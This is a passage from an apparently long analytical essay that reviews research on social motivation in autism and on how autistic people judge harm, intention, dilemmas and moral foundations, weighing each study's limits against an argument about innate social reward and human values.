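Even if we believe these accounts, they don't show how common the longing is. Jaswal and Akhtar acknowledged that they focused on autistic people who say they are interested in others, because the scientific literature had neglected that perspective and because it challenged the hypothesis. Testimony chosen this way can refute the claim that all autistic people have low social motivation, but not the claim that their motivation is lower on average. Chevallier and colleagues did predict something close to the first claim, that nearly all would have low social motivation.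 But researchers could collect many such accounts even if the average were much lower. If the average difference were a full standard deviation, about three times the estimate in the previous section, roughly one autistic person in six would still find company more rewarding than the average non-autistic person does.

A more serious objection is that some of the people whom Jaswal and Akhtar quoted may not have written the words attributed to them. *Social motivation in autism* reports that about half a dozen of them used some form of facilitated communication. In the original method, a helper supports the hand or arm of a person who speaks little or not at all while that person picks out letters. To check who is writing, researchers can use a message-passing test, in which they show the person and the helper different pictures, such as a key and a cup, and ask the person to type what they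 saw. If the person types "cup" when only the helper saw the cup, the answer came from the helper. The Transmitter reports that such tests largely discredited the method, because people answered correctly only when their helpers knew the answers.

Newer variants avoid touch. In the rapid prompting method, the helper holds up a letter board and gives spoken or physical prompts. RCSLT's *Facilitated communication*, from the professional body for British speech and language therapists, cites a systematic review that found no sound studies showing that this method works. Jaswal has used eye-tracking to study people who spell in a similar way, and found that they look at most letters about half a second before pointing to them, which suggests they are not pointing at random. But they could also look at a letter because the helper had tilted the board or changed expression. A message-passing test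 would rule that out, but eye-tracking does not.

Vyse and colleagues made the same objection in a commentary that the journal published with the article, and it is a strong one. A helper who believes that the person beside them longs for friendship might unknowingly spell that out. But excluding these statements does not show that these people lack the wish. Roughly a quarter to a third of autistic people have little or no functional speech, and without the facilitated accounts there is very little testimony from them either way. Some do communicate independently, with manual signs or with electronic devices that nobody else holds, and the objection does not apply to their accounts.

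Self-reports from autistic people who speak can also be unreliable. Alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions, is common in autism but not part of it. A person with alexithymia may overestimate or underestimate how much they enjoyed an evening with friends.

### Asking and measuring the same people

A larger study, whose results appeared in 2026, collected both kinds of evidence. *Supporting data for "Multidimensional Explorations of Social Functioning in Autism Spectrum Disorder"* (Li, 2025) describes the study's 104 autistic participants, aged 14 to 23, and 192 non-autistic participants of similar age. Participants watched a film with people dancing on one side of the screen and geometric shapes moving on the other, while a camera tracked their gaze. They also chose repeatedly between two locked boxes, one holding a short film of a smiling person and the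 other a film of household objects, and had to click on up to three locks to open the box they chose. They answered a questionnaire about why they wanted friends, and their parents rated their social motivation.

All four measures pointed to lower social motivation in the autistic group. Autistic participants looked less at the dancers, and the odds that they would choose a box were about half as high when it held a smiling person. They agreed less strongly than non-autistic participants that they wanted friends for fun, and more strongly that they saw no reason to have friends. The groups did not differ in how much they wanted friends for outside benefits such as party invitations. Hedger and colleagues had found almost no difference in social seeking between groups with similar non-verbal IQ. Li's groups also had similar non-verbal IQ, so the film-choice result is evidence that a difference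 can remain after matching.

Li may have enlarged the gaps by including autistic people only if they scored at least 30 out of 50 on a questionnaire of autistic traits. The questionnaire covers, among other things, whether a person enjoys social occasions, so autistic people who do were more likely to be excluded.

The measures were also inconsistent for individuals. Autistic participants who looked more at the dancers tended to choose more films of people, but neither result was related to how much they reported wanting friends. Parents' ratings of autistic participants did not match the participants' own ratings, although the two were weakly related in the non-autistic group. Parents mostly see how often a son or daughter goes out or starts a conversation, which may differ from how much he or she wants to. If all these measures captured a single quantity, social motivation, they should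 have agreed better.

Thirty-two of the autistic participants also answered open questions about friendship. Many described joy, comfort and belonging, usually in a small, stable circle and around a shared activity. Others found friendships tiring to keep up or did not want more of them. People who care about friendship may have been more willing to write about it, so little can be concluded from the proportions. But the answers make it hard to interpret the lower average scores as general indifference to people.

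### What changes in the first months of life

A 14-year-old has had time to learn that company is unpleasant, so only studies of infants can test premise 2. Clinicians cannot diagnose autism at birth, so researchers recruit the infant siblings of autistic children and follow them until they are old enough to be diagnosed. About a fifth of these siblings turn out to be autistic.

In *Attention to eyes is present but in decline in 2–6-month-old infants*, Jones and Klin enrolled 110 infants, 59 of whom had an autistic sibling. The infants came in up to ten times between the ages of 2 and 24 months to watch videos of a woman behaving as a caregiver would. At age three, 13 of the children met the criteria for autism. Only two of the 13 were girls, so the researchers compared the 11 autistic boys with 25 non-autistic boys.

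At two months, the autistic boys looked at the woman's eyes about as much as the other boys did, although Jones and Klin had expected them to look less from the start. Between two and six months, looking at the eyes rose by 3.6% a month in the non-autistic boys (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.9) and fell by 4.8% a month in the autistic boys (1.7 to 7.9). By 24 months, the autistic boys looked at eyes about half as much as the others and at objects about twice as much. The two groups spent similar amounts of time looking at the mouth and at the screen as a whole. Boys whose looking at the eyes fell more steeply over the full two years had more marked social differences at the end, but the fall before six months did not predict this by itself.

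These results come from 11 boys, ten of whom had an autistic sibling. Six further boys, two of them autistic, followed the expected paths, which would happen by chance one time in 64. Good eye-tracking data are also hard to get from a two-month-old, and the eyes make up a small part of any picture, so an error of a few millimetres matters. A difference by about six months has much wider support than the earlier decline from a normal level at two months. *Reduced engagement with social stimuli in 6-month-old infants*, by a separate team (Jones, Venema and colleagues, 2016), reported such a difference, and *A Developmental Social Neuroscience Perspective on Infant Autism Interventions* places reduced attention to faces, eyes and voices at six to eight months.

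If the decline is real, it counts against the idea of a missing innate reward. Suppose an infant's genes set the reward r for seeing eyes close to zero. In the temporal-difference equation, there would then be no reward to raise the prediction V attached to eyes, so she should never come to seek them out. She should look at eyes little from the first weeks, rather than an ordinary amount at first and less later.

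The hypothesis could still be correct. *Abnormal visual attention to simple social stimuli in 4-month-old infants* (Di Giorgio, Rosa-Salva and colleagues, 2021) describes a disagreement about whether the social differences of autism exist from birth or emerge at around two to three months, when the cortex takes over from older structures deep in the brain. A newborn's gaze may go to eyes by reflex, whether or not eyes are rewarding. Once the reflex fades, reward would have to keep the gaze there, and an infant without that reward would look less and less, as Jones and Klin found. A reward can also be innate without working at birth, just as adult teeth are innate but grow in years later.

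The decline therefore counts against the claim that autistic infants are born without a tendency to orient to people, but only mildly against the claim that they get less reward from people. Other explanations fit about equally well. Eyes might become uncomfortable to look at as an infant's vision sharpens, or a difference in learning might make eyes less informative. Whatever the cause, it operates within the first months of life, so it can't be years of being mocked or misunderstood by other children.

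### Enjoying company and finding it costly

A person can get the usual pleasure from company but also more discomfort, like a child who stays away from a playground because it is painfully loud.

Anxiety, which is common among autistic people, can also deter them from social contact. The social motivation scale that parents in Li's study completed includes items on social anxiety and inhibition, so a child who badly wants to join a game but is too frightened to ask will score as less motivated. Bagg and colleagues examined the role of anxiety in *Testing the social motivation theory of autism* (2024), using a film-choice task with autistic and non-autistic adolescents. Those who chose fewer social films had more autistic traits, and controlling for anxiety weakened this association but did not remove it. Anxiety may therefore account for part of the apparent difference in motivation, though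 a study at one point in time cannot show whether fear reduces social interest or low interest leaves people less practised and more afraid.

Unpredictability seems to matter even to infants. *A Developmental Social Neuroscience Perspective on Infant Autism Interventions* reviews a study in which infants later found to be autistic looked less at an adult's face than other infants did. The difference was clearest when the adult spoke or tickled them, and less clear when the adult sang or played with a toy. Songs and toys are more predictable and probably less arousing. Low reward from faces would not obviously produce this pattern, since the face is the same in every case. The small, stable friendships that Li's participants preferred may also make social contact more predictable in adult life.

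The pain of noise and the discomfort of eye contact are innate signals, so they belong to the reward function. A defender of premise 1 could therefore say that autism alters social reward by adding a punishment that usually comes with people. But this differs from the natural experiment the argument describes, because it leaves in place the pleasure of someone's affection or happiness, which is a more likely source of moral concern than tolerance of noise.

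Other people's behaviour can also make company difficult. In 2012 Damian Milton proposed that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, which he called the double empathy problem. A non-autistic manager may hear an autistic colleague's flat tone as boredom, while the colleague misses the manager's hint that the meeting is over. Both leave a little less keen to talk again, but the manager has plenty of other people around who communicate as he does, and his colleague may have none. If Milton is right, autistic people should get on more easily with one another. They often report that they do, although two autistic people with different interests or sensory needs can still be a poor match.

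On this view, as with rejection by classmates, the innate reward for company can be ordinary and the difference in motivation learned. If unhappy experience were the main cause, social motivation would probably fall as such experience accumulates. But Li found no relation between age and social motivation from 14 to 23, though the damage might have been done before 14. Neither misunderstanding nor rejection can explain the infant findings, because the people in a video cannot misunderstand or reject the baby watching it. Unhappy experience more plausibly adds to an early difference than creates all of it.

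Camouflaging, or hiding autistic traits to fit in, is further evidence that many autistic people want something from others. Some rehearse conversations, copy other people's gestures or force themselves to make eye contact, often under considerable psychological strain. Autistic people who compensate in this way often report high social motivation. This effort is better evidence of a strong wish than a few mouse clicks, but the wish may be for friendship, for a job or to avoid bullying, and only the first is clearly a wish for social reward. Camouflaging also distorts the samples, because a girl who copies her classmates well may never be diagnosed, which would make the diagnosed group look less sociable than autistic people as a whole.

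### What the oxytocin trial tested

An experiment that raised social reward directly would be more informative than any of these comparisons. Oxytocin seemed to offer a way to do this, because several small trials had found that a single dose of the nasal spray improved autistic people's performance on measures of social understanding or motivation. Many families had already tried the spray.

In *Intranasal Oxytocin in Children and Adolescents with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Sikich, Kolevzon and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 290 autistic children aged 3 to 17 to a daily oxytocin spray or a placebo for 24 weeks. Almost half the children analysed had minimal speech, which is unusual in this literature. Caregivers rated each child's social withdrawal on a scale from 0 to 39. Scores improved by 3.7 points with oxytocin and 3.5 with placebo, a difference of 0.2 (95% confidence interval from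 1.5 in favour of oxytocin to 1.0 in favour of placebo). The researchers had decided in advance that a five-point difference would matter clinically, so the trial all but rules out a useful average effect at these doses. On a scale of social motivation, the placebo group improved slightly more. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Intranasal Oxytocin in Children and Adolescents with Autism Spectrum Disorder* notes that an accompanying editorial concluded that the results do not support unlicensed use of oxytocin to treat autism.

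The null result is evidence against a simple version of the social motivation hypothesis, in which autistic children lack oxytocin and would seek more company if they had it. It provides little evidence about the hypothesis in general. Researchers do not know how much of the spray reaches the brain, and Sikich and colleagues did not measure whether it made company more enjoyable. The withdrawal scale had not been formally validated, and it records behaviour that caregivers see, which anxiety and noise affect as much as pleasure does. A ten-year-old has also had years to form habits, and if weak reward in infancy had led her to learn less about people, six months of stronger reward might not undo that.

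A positive result would have been nearly as hard to interpret, because a drug can help without correcting a deficit, as aspirin does with headaches. Oxytocin might have increased sociability in autistic children whose social reward was already ordinary, as some experiments suggest it does in non-autistic adults.

### Which autistic people would make a clean case

The argument from autism depends on there being people whose social reward is low, has been low since infancy and would stay low in good conditions. Autistic people in general do not fit that description. Some badly want friends and are lonelier than their non-autistic peers, while others have few friends and do not seem to mind. Many like being with a few familiar people in a quiet room and dislike almost all other socialising. Premise 1 is probably false, in the sense the argument requires, for those who want friends or are comfortable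 only with familiar company, because they find company rewarding when it goes well.

The claim that autistic people want less social contact from birth is most plausible for those who take little pleasure in others even when they are calm, among people they know and free to leave. Such people very probably exist, since social interest varies widely in everyone, and low interest may be more common among autistic people than among others. Nobody knows what share of autistic people they make up. Asking whether people are lonely is a better way to identify them than counting friends, since someone who is content alone needs less company than someone who is miserable alone. But a person who is content alone at thirty may have adjusted over many years to being left out, so their contentment doesn't establish what they found rewarding at six months.

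Jones and Klin, Li, and Sikich and colleagues all selected people by diagnosis, not by how rewarding they find company. A stricter test would measure social reward in each child early and repeatedly, using familiar people rather than photographs of strangers, and then follow the children who scored lowest, whether or not they were autistic. Choosing between two films requires no speech, so such a test could include autistic people who speak little or not at all. Studies of moral judgment have mostly left them out too.

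## How autistic people judge harm, intention and broken rules

Most research on moral judgment in autism relies on short stories. A participant reads or hears that one person hit, cheated or poisoned another, then rates how wrong the act was or how much punishment it deserves. The method requires a good deal of language, so these studies have mostly left out autistic people who speak little. For those who can take part, the method tests premise 3, that autistic people hold broadly human values, far more directly than tracking their gaze.

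An unusual rating can have two different causes. Suppose a guest trips over a rug and breaks a vase, and his host blames him. She may not have noticed that he tripped, and so misread his intentions. Or she may know that he tripped but believe that people who break things are at fault anyway. Only the second would be a difference in values, because it involves a belief about what matters. Many studies of autism record the blame without establishing its cause.

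### Hitting a child and wearing pyjamas to school

The moral–conventional distinction is the difference between acts judged wrong whatever the rules say and acts judged wrong only because a rule forbids them. To test whether a child makes this distinction, a researcher describes a boy who breaks a rule by hitting a classmate and another who breaks a rule by wearing pyjamas to school. The researcher asks how bad each act was and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher had allowed it. According to *Mental State Understanding and Moral Judgment in Children with Autistic Spectrum Disorder* (Margoni and Surian, 2016), by the age of three non-autistic children judge hitting more harshly and think its wrongness depends less on what an authority permits.

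Blair (1996), in *Brief report: Morality in the autistic child*, worked with ten schools to test autistic children. The children drew the distinction whether or not they passed simple tests of theory of mind. This was surprising, because it is natural to think that children learn hitting is wrong by imagining how the victim feels. Blair proposed that autistic children react to signs of distress, such as crying, in the usual way, and that this reaction leads them to treat hitting differently from wearing pyjamas. Grant and colleagues (2005) cite a later experiment in which Blair found that autistic children do have the bodily responses that go with empathy. If Blair is right, the reaction to distress is an example of the redundancy that premise 4 has to exclude.

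A reaction to distress cannot fully explain these judgements, though. In 2006 Leslie, Mallon and DiCorcia added "cry baby" stories, in which someone is upset without having been wronged. For example, a boy who has finished his own biscuit might cry because he also wants a girl's, which she then eats. A child who judged by tears alone would blame the girl, but autistic children with marked difficulties in theory of mind could tell such cases from those with a real victim. Tears may still influence how bad they think a wrong act is. Margoni and Surian describe another experiment in which autistic children, unlike non-autistic children, judged a wrong act more harshly if it made the victim cry.

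Zalla and colleagues (2011) gave autistic adults stories about moral, conventional and disgusting acts. The adults distinguished moral from conventional wrongs but, as Margoni and Surian report, did not rate moral violations as more serious than disgusting acts such as drinking tomato soup from the bowl at a dinner party. They also gave poorer reasons for their judgments. Patil, Melsbach and colleagues (2016) report in *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments* that non-autistic people usually justify the distinction between moral and conventional wrongs by pointing to the victim's suffering, whereas autistic people rely more on rules.

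The test gives good evidence that autistic people recognise the same wrongs as others, but little evidence of why those wrongs matter to them. Adults tell children both "we don't hit" and "we don't wear pyjamas to school", and seldom explain which rule would still apply if a teacher gave permission to break it, so a child who had only memorised the rules would have to guess. But adults also react much more sharply to hitting, and an observant child could work out from this which rules are serious.

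Researchers also disagree about how sharply autistic children make this distinction. Margoni and Surian count a 2012 study by Shulman and colleagues among those that found the distinction intact, while Hernández-Conde and Vicente (2025), in *Assessing the Knobe Effect in Autistic and Non-Autistic Individuals*, cite the same study as finding that autistic children are less strict about it. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a group can make a distinction reliably but less firmly than another group does.

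### Crossing intention with outcome

The boy who hits his classmate means to hurt him and succeeds, so a child can condemn him by attending to either the intention or the injury. To separate the two, researchers vary them independently. The Transmitter's *‘Mind blindness’ affects moral reasoning in autism* describes one of the stories in a well-known experiment, which concerns sugar and poison. Someone in an unfamiliar chemical factory gives another person a white powder. The story has four versions:

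| | The powder is sugar, and nobody is hurt | The powder is poison, and the other person dies |
|---|---|---|
| **The giver believes it is sugar** | Neutral act | Accidental harm |
| **The giver believes it is poison** | Attempted harm | Intentional harm |

Accidental and attempted harm are the informative versions, because intention and outcome conflict in them. Someone who judged only by outcome would condemn the accident and excuse the failed poisoning, while someone who judged only by intention would do the reverse. Most non-autistic adults consider both but give intention more weight, so they judge the failed poisoner more severely.

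Moran, Young and colleagues (2011), in *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism*, gave 24 such stories, six of each type, to 13 autistic and 15 non-autistic adults. Participants rated each act from 1 (completely forbidden) to 7 (completely permissible) while the whole story stayed on the screen. The autistic adults had already done as well as a non-autistic group on a false-belief task in which they had ten seconds to read each story.

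The groups differed only on accidental harm. Autistic participants judged it less permissible than non-autistic participants by about 1.1 standard deviations, but the sample was so small that the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.9. Across all the stories with an innocent intention, including those in which nobody was hurt, the average rating was 4.59 in the autistic group and 5.54 in the non-autistic group. Non-autistic participants clearly judged attempted harm worse than accidental harm, but the difference was not statistically reliable in the autistic group.

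Moran and colleagues concluded that autistic adults rely too little on innocent intentions because of a lasting difference in theory of mind, which doesn't show up in simple false-belief tasks because they are too easy. The researchers compared their autistic participants to young non-autistic children, who pass false-belief tasks by age four or five but still blame people for accidents. At four, many children think that someone who accidentally misdirects a lost traveller while trying to help is naughtier than someone who tries to misdirect him and fails. Children become more forgiving of accidents between the ages of about 5 and 11.

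The ratings of attempted harm are a problem for this comparison. Four-year-olds who judge by results would excuse someone who gives another person sugar believing it is poison. Autistic participants condemned such acts about as strongly as everyone else. The giver's belief was the only thing to condemn, so they must have understood it and thought that it mattered.

Moran and colleagues also acknowledged that their task has no correct answers. A visitor to a chemical factory who assumes that a white powder is sugar has arguably been careless, so a participant could understand that she meant no harm and still hold her responsible for not checking.

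### Misreading intentions or valuing them less

A simple formula helps to separate the possible explanations:

blame = a × I + b × O

Here I is how bad the person's state of mind seems to the judge, and O is how bad the outcome is. The weights a and b are how much the judge thinks each matters. A difference in reading intentions changes I, and a difference in values changes a or b.

If autistic adults thought intentions mattered less, a would be smaller and they would judge attempted harm less harshly, but the study did not find this. If they thought outcomes mattered more, b would be larger and they would judge both accidents and intentional killings more harshly, although people already rate intentional killing so severely that an increase might not show. If a death made the giver's state of mind seem worse to them than it was, the term I would be larger after accidents, and only accidents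 would attract more blame. This last explanation best fits the ratings in Moran and colleagues' study, but a larger b remains possible.

Answers to direct questions about intention support the same explanation. Margoni and Surian report a 2013 study by Buon and colleagues in which autistic adults rated accidental harm as more punishable and more intentional than non-autistic adults did. Caring more about outcomes would explain why they rated it as more punishable, but not why they rated it as more intentional.

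*Emotional descriptions increase accidental harm punishment and its cortico-limbic signatures* (Fittipaldi, Armony and colleagues, 2023) varied how vividly stories described harm. While in an fMRI scanner, 30 autistic and 27 non-autistic Spanish-speaking adults read 24 stories in which a man called John harmed someone or damaged their property. Half of the harms were accidental. About half of each group read graphic descriptions, and the rest read plain descriptions of equally severe harm. Participants then chose a punishment from 1 (none) to 9 (severe).

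With plain descriptions, autistic and non-autistic participants punished accidents about equally. With graphic descriptions, autistic participants punished accidents more than non-autistic participants did, and more than autistic participants who had read the plain versions. Graphic language made non-autistic participants harsher about intentional harm instead. It seems more likely that a vivid injury makes it harder for autistic adults to give an innocent intention its usual weight than that they simply give outcomes more weight. If they did, they should have punished accidents more in both conditions, because John did the same damage in both. A stricter standard of care would also have raised their ratings in both. In the graphic condition, autistic participants also had more activity than non-autistic participants in brain areas including the amygdala and insula, which are involved in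 emotion and in many other functions.

Each combination of group and wording had only 13 to 15 people, so the study could have missed a modest difference in the plain condition. Fittipaldi and colleagues also did not correct their comparisons of punishment ratings for multiple tests, and the crucial comparison between the groups had a p-value of 0.02. Their result is a good reason to doubt that autistic people consistently care more about outcomes, but another team needs to repeat it.

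In a study by Grant and colleagues, autistic children judged deliberate harm more severely than accidental harm, though they did not mention intention when they explained why. In a 2003 study by Steele and colleagues, autistic children aged 4 to 14 did not distinguish between someone who missed a meeting because the bus broke down and someone who had cancelled without telling anyone. Margoni and Surian's 2016 review concluded that autistic children rely on outcomes because they have trouble understanding other people's minds. But in a 2016 corrigendum to one of the review's diagrams, they noted that existing studies had mainly tested accidental harm rather than attempted harm.

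They then tested both in *Brief Report: Young Children with Autism Can Generate Intent-Based Moral Judgments* (Margoni, Guglielmetti and Surian, 2019), using a new task that made it easier to keep track of a character's intention and reach a judgment. Most of the time, autistic children blamed the character who had tried and failed to hurt someone and excused the one who had caused harm by accident. Margoni and colleagues concluded that autistic children had done poorly on earlier tasks because of the tasks' demands, not because they lacked the concept. The study does not establish that autistic children excuse accidents as readily as other children do. But a child who thought intentions were unimportant would have no reason to start judging by them when the task became easier.

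A larger study complicates the theory-of-mind explanation. *The Understanding of Wrongfulness by Autistic Individuals in the Criminal Justice System* (2025) had 55 autistic and 57 non-autistic adults read about criminal acts and explain why each was or was not wrong. Some versions stated the offender's intention or the harm, and others left them out. Explanations scored higher the more they mentioned intention and harm. Autistic participants scored lower overall, and the gap narrowed when the story stated the harm. Scores on a theory-of-mind test did not account for the gap when participants had to work out intention and harm for themselves, which is when difficulty with theory of mind should have mattered most if it were the cause.

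The scoring measured how fully participants explained their judgements, not whether they recognised a wrong. A participant who wrote only that burglary is against the law would score poorly, even if she had thought the harm to the householder too obvious to mention. Explanations of other people's crimes, written for a researcher, are also weak evidence of what anyone considers before acting, so they give only weak support to the study's suggestion that autistic people may not consider intention or harm when they themselves break the law.

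Non-autistic people do not judge intentions neutrally either. In a scenario devised by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, a company chairman approves a profitable programme after hearing that it will harm the environment, and says he does not care about the environment at all. Most people say he harmed it intentionally. If the programme instead helps the environment and he is equally indifferent, far fewer say he helped it intentionally. Zalla and Leboyer found in 2011 that when 20 autistic adults praised or blamed the chairman, their judgements depended less than those of non-autistic adults on whether they thought he had acted intentionally.

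Hernández-Conde and Vicente studied the same question in 99 autistic and 99 non-autistic adults. They expected outcomes to influence autistic participants' judgments of intention, and they expected these participants to hold the chairman to a stricter moral standard. They found some differences between the groups in both kinds of judgment. However, the autistic participants were native English speakers from an online research platform, while the non-autistic participants were mostly native Spanish speakers from three Spanish universities, and everyone read the stories in English. Language and culture could account for some of the differences.

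On balance, the evidence suggests that autistic people read and use intentions differently in difficult cases. There is little evidence that they think intentions matter less. They condemn failed attempts to harm, and the extra blame they give for accidents seems to shrink or disappear when the injury is less vivid or the task is easier. The difference may not come from theory of mind in the ordinary sense, because Moran and colleagues' stories stated what each person believed. Participants did not have to infer that belief, only weigh it against a death.

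### The switch and the footbridge

Almost everyone agrees that accidents deserve less blame than murder, so judgments about accidents reveal little about how people rank their values. Sacrificial dilemmas force a choice between two things that most people value. In the switch version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it toward one person. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large man into its path. Both actions kill one person to save five, yet most adults would pull the lever and refuse to push.

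Psychologists call the choice to sacrifice one person "utilitarian", after the moral theory that recommends whatever does the most good overall. They use the term whatever the person's reasons for the choice. According to a widely used account, careful reasoning about harms and benefits inclines people to accept the sacrifice, while an emotional aversion to physically harming someone inclines them to reject it. If autistic people felt less of this aversion, they should be more willing to push.

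Some studies have found this pattern. *Selective impairment of cognitive empathy for moral judgment in adults* (Gleichgerrcht, Torralva and colleagues, 2012) tested autistic adults. *Development of Moral Judgments in Impersonal and Personal Dilemmas* (Labusch, Perea and colleagues, 2022) tested 66 autistic and 61 non-autistic people aged 6 to 18. Labusch and colleagues also give figures from a 2019 study by Schaller and colleagues of 16 autistic and 22 non-autistic adolescents. The table gives the percentage of each group who chose to sacrifice one person.

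| Study | Age group | Switch: autistic / non-autistic | Footbridge: autistic / non-autistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleichgerrcht and colleagues | Adults | 78% / 72% | 36% / 14% |
| Schaller and colleagues | 14 to 18 | 60% / 57% | 20% / 9% |
| Labusch and colleagues | 6 to 18 | 100% / 95% | 92% / 39% |

The groups answered the switch dilemma alike in all three studies and differed only over pushing. The gap among Schaller and colleagues' adolescents was not statistically significant. Labusch and colleagues' gap was very large and seems to come from development. The youngest children in both groups nearly always chose to push, but non-autistic children became much less willing with age, while autistic children changed far less. Labusch and colleagues' figure of 92% for autistic participants is also far above those for autistic adolescents and adults in the other studies, so the procedure probably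 contributed too.

The autistic children who chose to push rated pushing as more appropriate than non-autistic children who made the same choice did. They also reported feeling less calm about it (2.9 against 3.4 on a six-point scale), so they were not indifferent to what they had chosen. A child who finds pushing upsetting but still thinks it is right to push to save five people agrees with many utilitarian philosophers.

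Patil and colleagues did not find that autistic adults were more willing to sacrifice someone. They gave 15 autistic and 16 non-autistic adults six dilemmas in which the sacrifice required direct physical harm, where Gleichgerrcht and colleagues had used one. The autistic group chose the sacrifice about 12 percentage points less often, but the difference was not significant, and the data were compatible with anything from 27 points less often to 4 points more often. Autistic participants also reported stronger emotion in every scenario, including practical problems with no moral content.

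Patil and colleagues suspected that alexithymia and autistic traits had opposing influences that cancelled out. Seven of the 15 autistic participants had alexithymia at a clinical level, compared with none of the non-autistic participants. Within the autistic group, those with more marked alexithymia were more willing to sacrifice someone once the researchers allowed for autistic traits. They also tended to report less empathic concern, which means feeling for another person's distress and wanting it relieved. Once the researchers allowed for alexithymia, participants with more autistic traits were less willing to make the sacrifice, apparently because they felt more personal distress, which means becoming upset oneself in an emotional situation.

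If this is right, a study's footbridge results will depend partly on how many of its autistic participants have alexithymia. A sample with many such people would seem more utilitarian than a sample with few, which could explain why the studies conflict. But Patil and colleagues fitted a model with several linked variables to data from 15 people, and they acknowledged that estimates from so small a sample are unstable.

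Another study does not fit their account easily. Brewer, Marsh and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Alexithymia on Judgments*, matched autistic and non-autistic participants for alexithymia and asked them how morally acceptable various emotive statements were. According to Patil and colleagues, alexithymia predicted the judgments of the non-autistic participants but not those of the autistic participants. The two studies used different tasks, so both results could be correct, but it is still unclear how alexithymia affects autistic people's moral judgments.

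Responses to the dilemmas therefore don't settle whether autistic people rank values differently. The best evidence for a difference is that autistic children keep choosing to save the greater number at ages when other children have stopped. Even if that result holds up, it concerns a conflict between values that non-autistic adults and moral philosophers also disagree about.

### The same verdict for different reasons

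In *Dual process in moral decision making in autistic adults without intellectual disability*, Rajerison, Desnavailles and colleagues (2025) asked 30 autistic and 31 non-autistic adults, with an average age of 39, to judge six moral dilemmas and give their reasons. The dilemmas included the switch, the footbridge and the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. Participants answered some questions immediately and others after 20 seconds of reflection.

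The two groups mostly made the same decisions at both speeds, except in their immediate answers to the Heinz dilemma. They again judged an accident differently, disagreeing on how acceptable the action was in a story about an accidental collision. They also gave different justifications for four of the six dilemmas, including the switch and the footbridge.

If autistic people justify their moral judgments differently, they might be reaching the same verdicts as other people from different motives, such as respect for a rule instead of concern for the victim. The moral–conventional test helps to distinguish these two motives by asking whether hitting would still be wrong if a teacher allowed it. Autistic children generally say that it would, so their judgment evidently does not depend on the teacher's rule, whatever reason they give.

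Justifications also depend on verbal skill. Takeda and colleagues found in 2007 that autistic children with greater verbal ability scored higher on moral reasoning, but found no such relationship among non-autistic children. A participant who says "because it's wrong" may have a reason she cannot easily put into words, or may not realize that the researcher wants a longer answer. So when ratings and choices conflict with explanations, the ratings and choices are better evidence.

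Researchers' starting theory also affects how they describe their results. Dempsey, Moore and colleagues (2019), in *Morality in autism spectrum disorder*, reviewed 29 studies of autistic children and adults and described the findings as diverse. They observed that the field had mostly assumed that moral development depends on understanding other people's minds. A researcher who assumes this will expect autistic people to judge badly, and may describe any difference from the non-autistic average as a failure. If an autistic person blames the visitor for not checking the powder, the researcher might call it an inability to forgive, although the same rating from a safety inspector would be seen as a sign of high standards. Dempsey and colleagues recommended that future studies try a framework that does not presume a deficit.

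Their criticism is more about how researchers interpret the ratings than about the ratings themselves, and a new framework would not make the samples more representative. Moran and colleagues' autistic participants had an average IQ of 120. Fittipaldi and colleagues excluded anyone with an IQ below 85, and Labusch and colleagues excluded children with a verbal IQ below 80. Autistic people with an intellectual disability are therefore largely missing from this evidence. Simpler tasks, like the one Margoni and colleagues designed for young children, would let more of them take part.

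## Which moral values autistic people endorse

Stories about single acts show which acts people condemn, but not as clearly how they rank their values. Two people can agree that a poisoning was wrong and still disagree about whether insulting a parent is as bad as cheating a friend. Researchers therefore study the ranking by asking each person about many kinds of wrong.

### Five moral foundations

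Most of this research uses moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed. It holds that humans evolved to acquire at least five kinds of moral intuition, from which every culture builds its moral code. Care is concern for the vulnerable and dislike of cruelty. Fairness means giving people what they are owed. Loyalty means putting one's group first, authority means respecting leaders and social order, and purity means keeping the body and sacred things from contamination. Care and fairness protect individuals, while the other three are called binding values because they centre on the group. In the adult questionnaire, people rate, for example, how relevant someone's emotional suffering is to right and wrong, and say whether some acts are wrong because they are unnatural.

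Non-autistic people already disagree about the binding values, which conservatives endorse more strongly than liberals do. Researchers also had reasons to expect autistic people to endorse these values either less or more strongly than other people do. If people come to value their group because belonging to it is rewarding, weak social reward should make loyalty weaker. But the autistic adults in Zalla's study had judged disgusting acts as severely as moral violations, which suggests a stronger concern with purity. Some studies of autistic adolescents had also found that they emphasized rules, which suggests more respect for authority.

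### Swearing at parents and eating soup with a fork

Dempsey, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children*, predicted that autistic children would be stricter about authority and purity. They tested 25 autistic and 23 non-autistic children aged 8 to 12, who listened to 24 short illustrated scenes. Each moral foundation had four scenes in which, for example, a child swore at his parents (authority), punched someone in the stomach (care), took all the cookies (fairness), told outsiders his club's password (loyalty) or burped loudly while eating (purity). In the other four scenes, someone broke a harmless social rule, such as by eating soup with a fork. If the children thought an act was bad, they showed how bad by choosing one of five red circles of increasing size, and said whether the culprit should be punished. Scores for each kind of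 scene ran from 0 to 20.

The autistic and non-autistic groups did not differ significantly on any of the five moral foundations. Both groups judged the care violations most severely, with averages of 16.9 in the autistic group and 17.1 in the non-autistic group. The autistic group judged the harmless scenes more severely, with an average of 8.5 against 4.3. When autistic children thought a harmless act was bad, they recommended punishment 77% of the time, compared with 32% for non-autistic children.

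Dempsey and colleagues describe the autistic children's greater readiness to punish as a trend, because the difference across all the scenes was not significant after correction for multiple tests. It was clearly significant for the harmless scenes alone, a comparison they had planned in advance. The autistic children still distinguished bad manners from violence, rating acts such as eating soup with a fork about half as bad as punching someone. Dempsey and colleagues suggest that autistic children may often be corrected for their own bad manners, and so expect other children to be punished too. The autistic group also had a lower average IQ (90 against 104), which the comparison of the harmless scenes did not take into account.

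Six children from each group also explained their answers. Contrary to prediction, the autistic children appealed to rules or consequences no more often than the others, and they more often said an act was fine because nobody was hurt. The sample was small and a researcher had picked the children partly for their verbal skills, so these interviews mainly show that not all autistic children explain their answers by appealing to rules.

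### What "no significant difference" can establish

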